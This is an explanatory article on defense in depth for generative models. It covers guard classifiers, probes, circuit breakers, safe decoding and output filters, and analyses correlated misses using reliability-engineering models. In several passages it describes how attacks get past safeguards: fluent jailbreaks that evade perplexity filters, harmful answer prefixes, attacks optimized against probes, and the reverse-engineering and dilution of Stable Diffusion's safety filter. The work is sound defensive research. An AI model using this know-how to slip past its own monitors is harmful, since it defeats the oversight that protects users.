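# Do layered defenses around a generative model compound? Safeguards at each stage and their correlated failures

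## What are the layers around a generative model, and how are they combined?

A generative language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse requests for harmful help, but attackers keep finding wordings, called jailbreaks, that get the model to answer anyway. Because training alone does not stop jailbreaks, developers add safeguards that filter requests, monitor the model's internal computation, change how it generates text, and check its answers. According to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the major AI companies and safety researchers have increasingly converged on this arrangement, usually called defense in depth.

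A safeguard can act at four stages: on the input, on the model's internal representations, during generation, or on the output. Each safeguard at a given stage is a layer, and all the layers around a model form its stack. A miss is a harmful case that a layer lets through, and a joint miss is one that every layer lets through. The four stages are a simplification, because a single method often works in more than one place. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 272 papers on attacks and defenses and gave many methods several labels for this reason.

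The usual measure of a defense is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attacker obtains a harmful answer. A judge, usually another model, scores each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not, and the rate is the average. Hong and colleagues caution that changing the target model, attack, defense, sample of requests, or judge can change the rate. They also found that the rate is sometimes low only because the model could not interpret requests the attack had rewritten. Neither the attack success rate nor the rate of false refusals (harmless requests that get no answer) means much alone, since a stack that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but refuses every harmless request.

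The kind of attacker used to test the stack also matters. An adaptive attacker adjusts the attack to the defenses in place, while a weaker test replays prewritten prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, note that defenses that looked robust against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once an attacker optimized against them.

### Input

Suppose a user asks for help with a crime and appends a string of gibberish that an optimization program has found to suppress the model's refusal. A likelihood filter, also known as a perplexity filter, can catch this before the model starts to answer. It uses a language model to compute how probable each token is given the tokens before it, and lets a prompt $X$ through only if the average surprise stays under a threshold $T$:

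$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1}) < T$$

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the perplexity threshold $T$ at the highest value found among plainly worded harmful requests, so their filter flags strange strings regardless of topic. It caught practically every optimized prompt on five models. A windowed version scores the prompt in ten-token chunks so that a long fluent text doesn't average out a short burst of gibberish. The filters also stopped ordinary instructions, about 6% of them in the plain version and 9% in the windowed one. Jain and colleagues considered that too many for a filter that discards what it flags, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defenses.

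An attack written in fluent sentences lacks the unusual text that a perplexity filter detects. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of fluently worded attacks at five thresholds. The detector flagged none of them at any threshold, including the 346 that were successful jailbreaks.

A guard classifier is a separate model, trained or prompted to label requests or answers as harmful based on their meaning. An early and influential example is *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned at Meta on 13,997 labeled prompts and responses. It takes a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the model's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories violated. The probability of that first word serves as a score, so an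 operator can make the guard stricter or more lenient by changing a threshold. The same network assesses both requests and answers, but these are separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and models mostly provide it.

### Internal representations

As the model processes the request, it computes a list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, for every token at every depth of the network. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes these activations as input. The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights, averages the results over the prompt, and compares the average with a threshold.

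Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the protected model computes anyway, while a guard classifier has to process the whole text again. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model. However, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Averaging scores across tokens dilutes the signal from a harmful passage in pages of harmless text, so one of the paper's designs uses the highest token score instead.

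A probe can score the model's answer as well as the user's request. The guardrail in *PGuard* (2026) scores the request before the answer begins, then scores each new token from the same computation that predicts the next token. A probe only produces a score, so another part of the system has to act on it.

Circuit breaking, by contrast, changes the model itself. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained a model on two sets of text. On harmful text, the training penalizes any similarity between the new model's internal states and those of the original:

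$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}, \mathrm{rep}_{\text{new}})\big)$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so the first penalty disappears once the new states are at right angles to the old ones. On harmless text, a second penalty on the distance between old and new states keeps them close together. If a jailbreak gets the trained model to start a harmful answer, the model no longer has the states it needs to continue, and the text breaks off or becomes incoherent. Over ten test conditions, the average attack success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon showed that the original evaluation had overestimated this robustness, at least against attackers who can manipulate the model's internal inputs directly.

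### Generation

The simplest way to influence generation is a safety prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's text. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied how safety prompts affect the internal states of eight open models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions with matched wording. Without a safety prompt, the models' internal states already separated the two groups well. Adding one pushed all the questions, including the harmless ones, toward refusal without noticeably sharpening the separation. The effect varied widely. One Mistral model complied with 65% of the harmful questions without a safety prompt, 20% with one prompt and 55% with a shorter one. Llama-2-chat complied with none of them in any condition, so the longer prompt brought it no measured benefit, while its refusals of harmless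 questions rose from 4% to 21%.

Altered decoding intervenes in the choice of each token. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, observed that even when a jailbreak succeeds, the opening words of a refusal still rank among the model's likelier next tokens. Their method runs a second copy of the model, fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, beside the original. It takes the tokens that rank high in both and gives each a new weight before normalizing:

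$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the original's probability, $p'$ is the copy's, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the copy gets. On a harmless request, the two mostly agree, so little changes. On a harmful one, the copy gives refusal tokens a higher probability, which makes the combined output more likely to refuse. The method does this only for the first few tokens and then returns to normal decoding, since attackers generally succeed by getting the model to open with agreement.

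A third technique, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), makes several copies of the prompt, randomly alters a percentage of the characters in each, and collects the model's answer to every copy. A judge labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and the user receives one of the answers from the majority group. The method works against attack strings of optimized gibberish because they are brittle. For some kinds of alteration, changing a tenth of the characters in the attack string brought the attack success rate below 1%. The method requires one run of the model per copy and somewhat reduces quality on ordinary tasks.

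Finally, a classifier can check the answer while the model is still writing it, and stop the model partway. The streaming guard in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels the prompt and then every token of the answer as safe, unsafe or controversial. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a small separate model reads the prompt and answer together and gives a verdict at each point of the answer in a single pass. Checking every token allows the fastest reaction, but a sentence fragment provides little evidence, and *SentGuard* (2026) reports that this approach leads to unstable decisions and frequent false alarms. Its guard waits for each complete sentence and checks it before releasing it.

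### Output

A check on the finished answer can use the most evidence, but it either delays delivery or comes after the user has seen the text. Hong and colleagues point out that when the model can act through tools, an output check cannot undo an action the model has already taken.

Some output classifiers evaluate only the answer. Others, which Cunningham and colleagues call exchange classifiers, evaluate it together with the request, because an answer can look harmless without the question. Their exchange classifier also screens the request alone and monitors the answer as it streams, so one network does what a diagram would show as several separate checks. Llama Guard likewise classifies both requests and answers. Counting the checks in a diagram can therefore overstate how many different detectors an attack has to get past.

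### Veto, escalation and weighted score

The simplest way to combine layers is to give each one a veto, so the user gets an answer only if every layer admits the case. Alotaibi and Ahmed study a stack of this kind with seven layers: a likelihood filter, a statistic for detecting odd tokens, a guard classifier, two probes at different depths, a safety prompt and a vote over perturbed copies. The safety prompt delivers no verdict, so it counts as missing a case when the model gives the harmful answer despite it.

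When any layer can veto a request, a harmful request succeeds only if every layer misses it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of their miss rates.

Escalation works differently. A cheap layer screens all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a costly one, which makes the decision. Cunningham and colleagues built a version in which about a tenth of traffic reached the larger classifier. In this design the costly layer never sees what the cheap one missed, so a harmful request needs to fool only one of the two. A harmless request, on the other hand, has to look suspicious to both before the user gets a refusal. Take two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests and flag 5% of harmless ones, and assume that they err independently:

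| Arrangement | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 10% | 5% |
| Two layers, veto | 1% | 9.75% |
| Two layers, escalation | 19% | 0.25% |

Developers wouldn't run a cascade at those settings. A flag from the first layer only uses some computation, so they set its threshold low and accept many false alarms to keep misses rare. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe alone admits low-scoring cases and blocks high-scoring ones, and only the uncertain cases in between go to a large language model. Sending 8% of cases onward gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the large model alone, although the error bars were wide. That is a good result for computation and accuracy, but the multiplication argument does not explain it.

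A weighted score adds the layers' scores together and compares the sum with a threshold. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues does this for cases that the probe has escalated, adding 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. A strong score in either direction from one layer can outweigh a weaker opposing score from the other. The miss rate of the sum depends on how the two scores vary together from case to case, so it can't be calculated from the layers' separate miss rates alone. The simple argument for multiplying miss rates therefore applies only to the veto, and only if the layers' misses are independent.

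### Defense in depth and the Swiss cheese model

The familiar picture of defense in depth comes from the study of accidents. The psychologist James Reason compared an organization's safety barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm follows when they line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that some holes are errors by frontline workers and others are latent, such as a poor management decision or a flawed design. The holes open and close at random, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that Reason's model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. But jailbreaks are deliberate, and an adaptive attacker searches for the place where the holes line up and can try again after each failure.

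Advice on protecting language models nevertheless relies on the same intuition. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes a minimal standard that combines monitors inside the model with "independent" input and output filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that practical guidance explicitly recommends stacking defenses because their mistakes are probably uncorrelated, a premise that needs testing. They also found that authors usually infer this from how different the mechanisms look.

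## When does adding a layer multiply protection?

The multiplication assumption is that miss rates multiply under a veto. For two layers, basic statistics gives the exact error when this assumption fails. The error depends on the miss correlation φ, which measures how strongly the layers tend to miss the same cases.

### The joint miss rate of two layers

Suppose two layers receive the same harmful requests, and each layer gets a score of 1 for a request it misses and 0 for one it stops. The layers' average scores are their miss rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate, $P_{12}$.

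The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is $P_{12} - p_1p_2$. A score that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a variance of $p(1-p)$. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances gives the correlation:

$$\varphi = \frac{P_{12} - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

Solving for the joint miss rate gives

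$$P_{12} = p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the joint miss rate under the multiplication assumption, and the second corrects for correlation. If each layer misses 10% of harmful requests, the square root equals 0.09 and the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ.

| Miss correlation (φ) | Requests both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second stops |
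|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.33 | 4% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, and the effect grows as the layers improve. If two layers each miss 1% of attacks independently, both will miss 0.01%. At φ = 0.1, both miss 0.11%, eleven times as much. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested language models as gatekeepers for the actions of AI agents and found two that each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of those actions, but both missed 5.2%.

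The formula is exact only for layers that receive the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a deployed stack often runs its layers in sequence, and that a layer that rewrites the prompt or adds text to it changes the next layer's input. The correlation φ also depends on the set of requests used to measure it, so a value measured on one set may not hold on another.

### The limits on the joint rate

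Two layers can't jointly miss more requests than the better one misses alone, so the joint miss rate is never higher than the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$. There is also a minimum. If one layer misses 60% of requests and the other misses 70%, their misses must overlap on at least 30%, since the total would otherwise exceed 100%. In general,

$$\max(0,\; p_1+p_2-1) \;\le\; P_{12} \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

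These limits also restrict φ. A correlation of 1 requires the two scores to match on every request, which is impossible if one layer misses more requests than the other. The strongest possible dependence occurs when the weaker layer misses everything the better one misses, plus some more. For $p_1 \le p_2$, the correlation is then

$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

With miss rates of 5% and 20%, the correlation between two layers' misses can be at most about 0.46. At that correlation, the 20% layer stops nothing that the 5% layer misses, though if the two layers were equally good, the second would still be quite useful. Yang therefore reports each correlation alongside the highest value it could have reached.

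Correlation shrinks the benefit of a second layer without necessarily removing it. The second layer lowers the miss rate from $p_1$ to $P_{12}$, a gain of

$$p_1\,\big(1 - \Pr(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})\big)$$

A second layer adds protection whenever it stops anything that gets past the first. A layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to how much it adds, because the rate covers all harmful requests, while the added protection depends only on those that would reach the user without that layer. In Yang's tests, adding rules about cloud services to a pattern-matching layer cut its miss rate on harmful actions from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when the improved layer was placed behind three language models, the stack let through exactly the same cases as before. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions on its own but still caught a few that all three models had missed.

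### Why layers built separately still fail together

Engineers met this problem decades before language models, in N-version programming, where several teams write programs to the same specification without communicating, and the system runs all the programs and takes a majority vote. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that separate development does not produce independent failures, even when the teams work entirely separately.

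Their model starts with the difficulty of each input. Imagine the whole population of programs that competent teams might write for a given specification. The difficulty of an input $x$, written $\theta(x)$, is the share of those programs that fail on it. If a developer picks two programs from this population at random, each fails on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)$, and knowing that one failed on that input reveals nothing about the other. The chance that both fail on $x$ is therefore $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all the inputs the system will receive gives

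$$P_{12} = E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the product of the two average failure rates. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is never negative and equals zero only if every input is equally hard. So the programs fail independently overall only when difficulty is constant. Eckhardt and Lee considered that unlikely in most applications, and argued that anyone who multiplies failure rates is implicitly assuming it.

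They illustrated the result with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Someone picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would give two tails 25% of the time. The true figure is half of 0.16 plus half of 0.36, or 26%. The coins don't influence each other, but they share a condition, so when one lands tails, the condition is a little more likely to be the one that favors tails.

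The same arithmetic applies to safeguards, with much larger consequences when a few attacks are far harder to stop than the rest. Suppose that any layer misses 90% of attacks with probability 0.01 and the other 10% with probability 0.9, and that the layers err independently on each attack. One layer misses

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 9.9\%$$

Two layers together miss

$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 8.1\%$$

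Multiplying the overall miss rates would have predicted that 1.0% of attacks get past both layers. The actual rate is higher because a miss by the first layer is strong evidence of a hard attack. Only 10% of all attacks are hard, but 91% of those that get past the first layer are, so the second layer misses 82% of the attacks that reach it. The miss correlation is 0.80, even though the layers have nothing in common except the attacks they receive.

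Adding more layers of the same kind helps very slowly:

| Layers | Joint miss rate | Prediction of the multiplication assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 0.001% |

After the second layer, almost everything that remains is hard, and each further layer stops only a tenth of it. Eckhardt and Lee found that voting among programs also helps less than independence would predict. They assumed that almost all inputs were easy, that a few would cause up to 10% of programs to fail, and that an average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude, but in their model it fell by about two. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took seventeen programs, rather than the five needed under independence.

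In some of their other examples, adding programs made the system less reliable, because a vote among more programs is more likely to reach the wrong answer on inputs that defeat most of them. By contrast, adding a layer with a veto can only lower the joint miss rate or leave it unchanged.

The model makes two assumptions that matter for safeguards. First, it treats inputs as random draws from a fixed distribution. An attacker who discovers which attacks are hard to stop can send only those, and in the example above 81% of them would get past both layers. Second, its results are averages over programs that teams might have written. Eckhardt and Lee note that a particular pair might fail on entirely different inputs. The model gives a reason to expect correlated failures, but a given stack has to be tested to find out how correlated its failures are.

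### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence appears in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They suspected that people working separately on a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes. They asked students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. An earlier experiment had already exposed many of the specification's ambiguities. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before entering the experiment.

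Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random test cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Of the students' programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127 tests with joint failures. The test statistic for independence was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

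About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. The first program failed every time the second did, which is the strongest dependence those two failure rates allow, yet the correlation between their failures is only about 0.4. Programs from both universities failed on the same tests, so a background shared by students at one university does not explain the joint failures.

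Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper claimed less than its reputation suggests. It covered one application and fairly short programs, and concluded only that redundancy may help less than independence would predict. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) highlight the often overlooked result that systems that took a vote among three of the 27 programs were, on average, about ten times more reliable than single programs. Some three-program systems were still considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average did not guarantee the reliability of any particular system.

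### How different methods can lower the correlation

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every program from the same population, so an input that is hard for one program is equally hard, on average, for the next. That is too pessimistic for a stack whose layers work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop with different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function. For one program from method A and one from method B,

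$$P_{12} = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose half of all attacks are strings of gibberish and half are fluent stories. Type A layers miss 2% of the gibberish and 38% of the stories, and type B layers do the reverse, so every layer misses 20% overall. Multiplying the miss rates gives 4% for any pair. But two type A layers jointly miss 7.2%, because both are weak against stories. One layer of each type jointly misses only 0.8%, and the correlation between their misses is about −0.2.

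Mixing methods helps even when the covariance is positive. The average of $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ can't be negative, so a mixed pair's joint miss rate is at most the average of the rates for two A layers and two B layers. Littlewood and Miller also showed that, other things being equal, a system that fails only if every program fails is most reliable when its programs are spread as evenly as possible across the available methods. With five programs and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

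In practice, other things are rarely equal. Littlewood and colleagues warn that if method B is much less reliable than A, one program from each can do worse than two from A, even though their failures overlap less. They also doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in advance. When Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from existing data, they got a positive value from Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one from a different experiment, which the later review considers rather contrived. So different mechanisms give reason to hope for low correlation, but the degree of dependence still has to be measured.

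### The beta factor

Reliability engineers faced the same problem with pumps, valves and generators. A nuclear plant may have several backup pumps, but one faulty maintenance procedure can disable them all. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) calls multiple failures from shared root causes "common cause failures". According to the report, most recent plant assessments had found that these failures contributed significantly to the risk of core damage.

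The simplest way to account for them is the beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables all the others too. If a component fails with probability $p$, then a shared cause strikes with probability $\beta p$, and the component fails for reasons of its own with probability $(1-\beta)p$. The probability that all $n$ components fail is approximately

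$$P_n \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^n$$

The second term shrinks quickly as the number of components grows, but the first does not change. The IAEA suggests a β of 0.1 as a presumably cautious value for a first screening. For layers that each miss 10%, this gives a joint miss rate of 1.8% with two layers and 1.07% with three. No number of layers can bring the rate below 1%. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the beta factor describes a small group of cases that defeat every layer, while all other cases are equally hard. For two components that rarely fail, β is close to φ.

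There is no reason to think a β of 0.1 is cautious for safeguards around a language model. Engineers estimate β from the failure records of physical equipment such as pumps, which don't face an attacker looking for a shared weakness. The formula is more useful for showing what limits a stack. Once the shared term dominates, another layer with the same weakness will add almost no protection, so improving the stack means removing the common cause.

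The beta factor also leaves out some kinds of dependence. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* excludes from "common cause" any case where one component's failure causes another's, because analysts normally model those cases directly. Escalation creates this kind of dependence, because the lightweight layer determines what reaches the compute-intensive one. Adding a correlation to the joint-miss formula would be the wrong way to analyze it.

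Engineers generally treat components of fully different designs as safe from common-cause failures. The IAEA warns, however, about components that look different but contain identical parts. The same caution applies to safeguards that look different on a diagram but rely on the same model or training data.

### False refusals follow the opposite rule

A veto also applies to harmless requests, and any one layer is enough to refuse them. If two layers flag shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of harmless requests, and both flag a share $f_{12}$, the stack refuses

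$$F = f_1 + f_2 - f_{12}$$

The subtraction avoids counting requests twice when both layers flag them. If the layers never flag the same harmless request, their false refusal rates add up. The more their false alarms overlap, the fewer harmless requests the stack refuses, down to the rate of the stricter layer alone. If two layers each flag 5% of harmless requests, the stack refuses 10% of them when there is no overlap, 9.75% when the false alarms are independent, and 5% when both layers always flag the same ones.

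The best pair of layers would therefore miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same harmless requests. This is mathematically possible because the two correlations are calculated from separate sets of requests. For the same reason, a developer can't use a low miss correlation to predict how many harmless requests a stack will refuse.

A second layer can add many false refusals because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its first layer misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones. Suppose a second layer has the same error rates and can also block a request on its own. If the two layers' errors are independent, adding the second reduces the harmful requests that get through from 100 to 10. It also adds about 47,000 false refusals, or more than 500 for each extra harmful request stopped. If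 the layers' misses have a correlation of 0.33 and their false alarms remain independent, 40 harmful requests get through, and the second layer adds about 790 false refusals for each extra harmful request stopped.

Like the joint-miss formula, this calculation assumes that every layer receives the same request. Alotaibi and Ahmed used measurements of each layer alone to estimate a false-refusal rate of 60% for their seven-layer stack, but the assembled stack's rate was 83%.

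A developer who adds layers has to make each one more lenient to keep the overall rate of false refusals constant. If the stack may refuse at most 5% of harmless requests, a single layer can flag 5%, but two independent layers can flag only about 2.5% each and seven only about 0.7% each. Each layer then misses more attacks, which offsets part of the gain from adding layers. A fair test therefore compares the stack with its best single layer at the same overall rate of false refusals. Used alone, that layer could have a stricter threshold and would miss fewer attacks than it does in the stack.

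## Why would different layers miss the same attack?

A miss correlation shows how strongly two layers fail together, but not why. A developer needs to know the reason to decide what to change. Replacing a shared component helps only if that component causes the joint misses. It won't help much if the attacks are hard for any layer to recognize.

### Dependence on the protected model

Five of the seven layers in the stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed studied depend on the protected model. The likelihood filter uses that model's token probabilities, and the two probes, the safety prompt and the vote over perturbed copies also work through it. Only the guard classifier and the token statistic, which involves no model, would work the same way around a different model.

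Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that when a prompt pushes the model away from its safe behavior, the filter, the probes and the vote also become more likely to make errors. They present this as a hypothesis to test. They also list other possible explanations, including the choice of harmful requests, the goal the attack optimizes, and the use of a single judge to score every answer.

The hypothesis draws on *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. When the researchers forced the base version, which had no safety training, to open with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. They also found that, over the course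 of harmful answers, the two versions' token probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that.

An attacker who gets past the opening of an answer therefore meets little resistance. When Qi and colleagues started the chat model's answer with five tokens of harmful text, the attack succeeded 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens it succeeded 57% of the time. They traced the weakness to the training data, since people rarely write examples in which an answer starts to comply and then refuses. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it also almost never produces the harmful openings that further training could penalize.

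To test whether this weakness lay behind several attacks, they fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful requests, with answers that often began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. Attack success rates fell for three quite different attacks:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the answer with five harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Adding an optimized string of gibberish to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
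| Sampling answers with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

This is good evidence that the three attacks exploit a common weakness, though the gibberish attack still worked fairly often. About half of the training answers were ordinary refusals with no harmful opening, so part of the improvement may come from additional safety training in general. The experiment also doesn't show that different layers miss the same attack, because it tested several attacks on one model rather than one attack on several safeguards.

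Two later papers make the connection to layers less certain. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed harmful text far into the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with standard training, so the concentration in the opening depends on the training method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations can reveal a harmful answer even when its output no longer reflects any safety training. The method inserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. A linear probe separates harmful from harmless answers much better at that marker than at the last word, and the separation improves as the answer gets longer. Although such a probe depends on the same model, it could stop a harmful answer after an attacker has suppressed the opening refusal.

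However, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a probe can fail completely under attack. On ordinary prompts, the probe scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 93% of the time. But it blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack moved their scores into the harmless range. The attacker was optimizing against the probe, so this does not show that prompts that fool the model will also fool its probes.

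If the shared model causes joint misses, two layers that depend on it should miss the same prompts more often than a pair that includes the token statistic. Finding no difference between the pairs would count against the hypothesis. Yang found almost no correlation between the misses of language models and those of a rule layer that uses no model output. That fits the hypothesis, but rules differ from language models in many other ways that could also explain the result.

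### One model in two parts of an image generator

Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released to the public in 2022, used the same model, OpenAI's CLIP, to process prompts and to screen images. CLIP has one encoder for text and another for images, which OpenAI trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* says the text encoder is from CLIP ViT-L/14. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists the same version as the image filter's parent model.

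In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code how the filter operated. It ran each finished image through CLIP's image encoder and compared the result with the stored encodings of 17 forbidden concepts. If the image was too similar to any of them, the filter blacked it out. The developers had published the encodings but not the words behind them, so the researchers encoded long lists of candidate words until they found matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 were sexual, and the filter did not block violence or gore.

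The filter also missed many sexual images when the prompt added unrelated detail. Nudity on a billboard above a street got through about half the time, because CLIP summarizes the whole image in one list of numbers and the street diluted the signal from the nudity. The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden or Penelope Cruz instead.

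These errors have different causes. The filter missed violence because its list of concepts left violence out, and a filter built on any other model would have missed it with the same list. Dilution and the false alarms come from how CLIP represents images, so another image filter that uses CLIP in the same way could make the same errors. However, Rando and colleagues tested only one filter, and CLIP's text encoder was part of the generator rather than a safeguard. The case confirms that an output filter can share a component with the system it checks, but it doesn't measure how often two layers fail together.

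The researchers reported their findings to the developers, who acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the concepts to spare users explicit content. Later generators changed the text encoder. According to *SafeGuider* (2025), Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a larger open version of CLIP, while Flux.1 combines the original ViT-L/14 with an unrelated language model. Filters changed less, and of the four that *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) tested, one matched keywords and three relied on CLIP features. One of those three screened prompts and two screened images, so a developer could combine a prompt filter with an image filter and both would depend on CLIP.

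Sharing a component can also make one safeguard interfere with another. SafeGuider classifies prompts using the output of the generator's text encoder. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) retrains that encoder to make harmful images less likely. Adding the retrained encoder to a stack with a filter like SafeGuider's would change the filter's input, so the developer would have to measure the filter's miss rate again.

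### Training data, policies and ancestry

Layers with no components in common can still learn the same mistakes. Two guard classifiers trained on the same labeled prompts may both miss the kinds of attack those prompts leave out. If a policy omits a category of harm, as Stable Diffusion's list omitted violence, every classifier trained to enforce it has the same gap. Guards fine-tuned from the same base model may also inherit its weaknesses. Most of the evidence comes from language models that answer questions or grade text, not from safeguards.

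In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the second it was 60%, compared with 33% at random. A smaller test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, also found strongly correlated errors.

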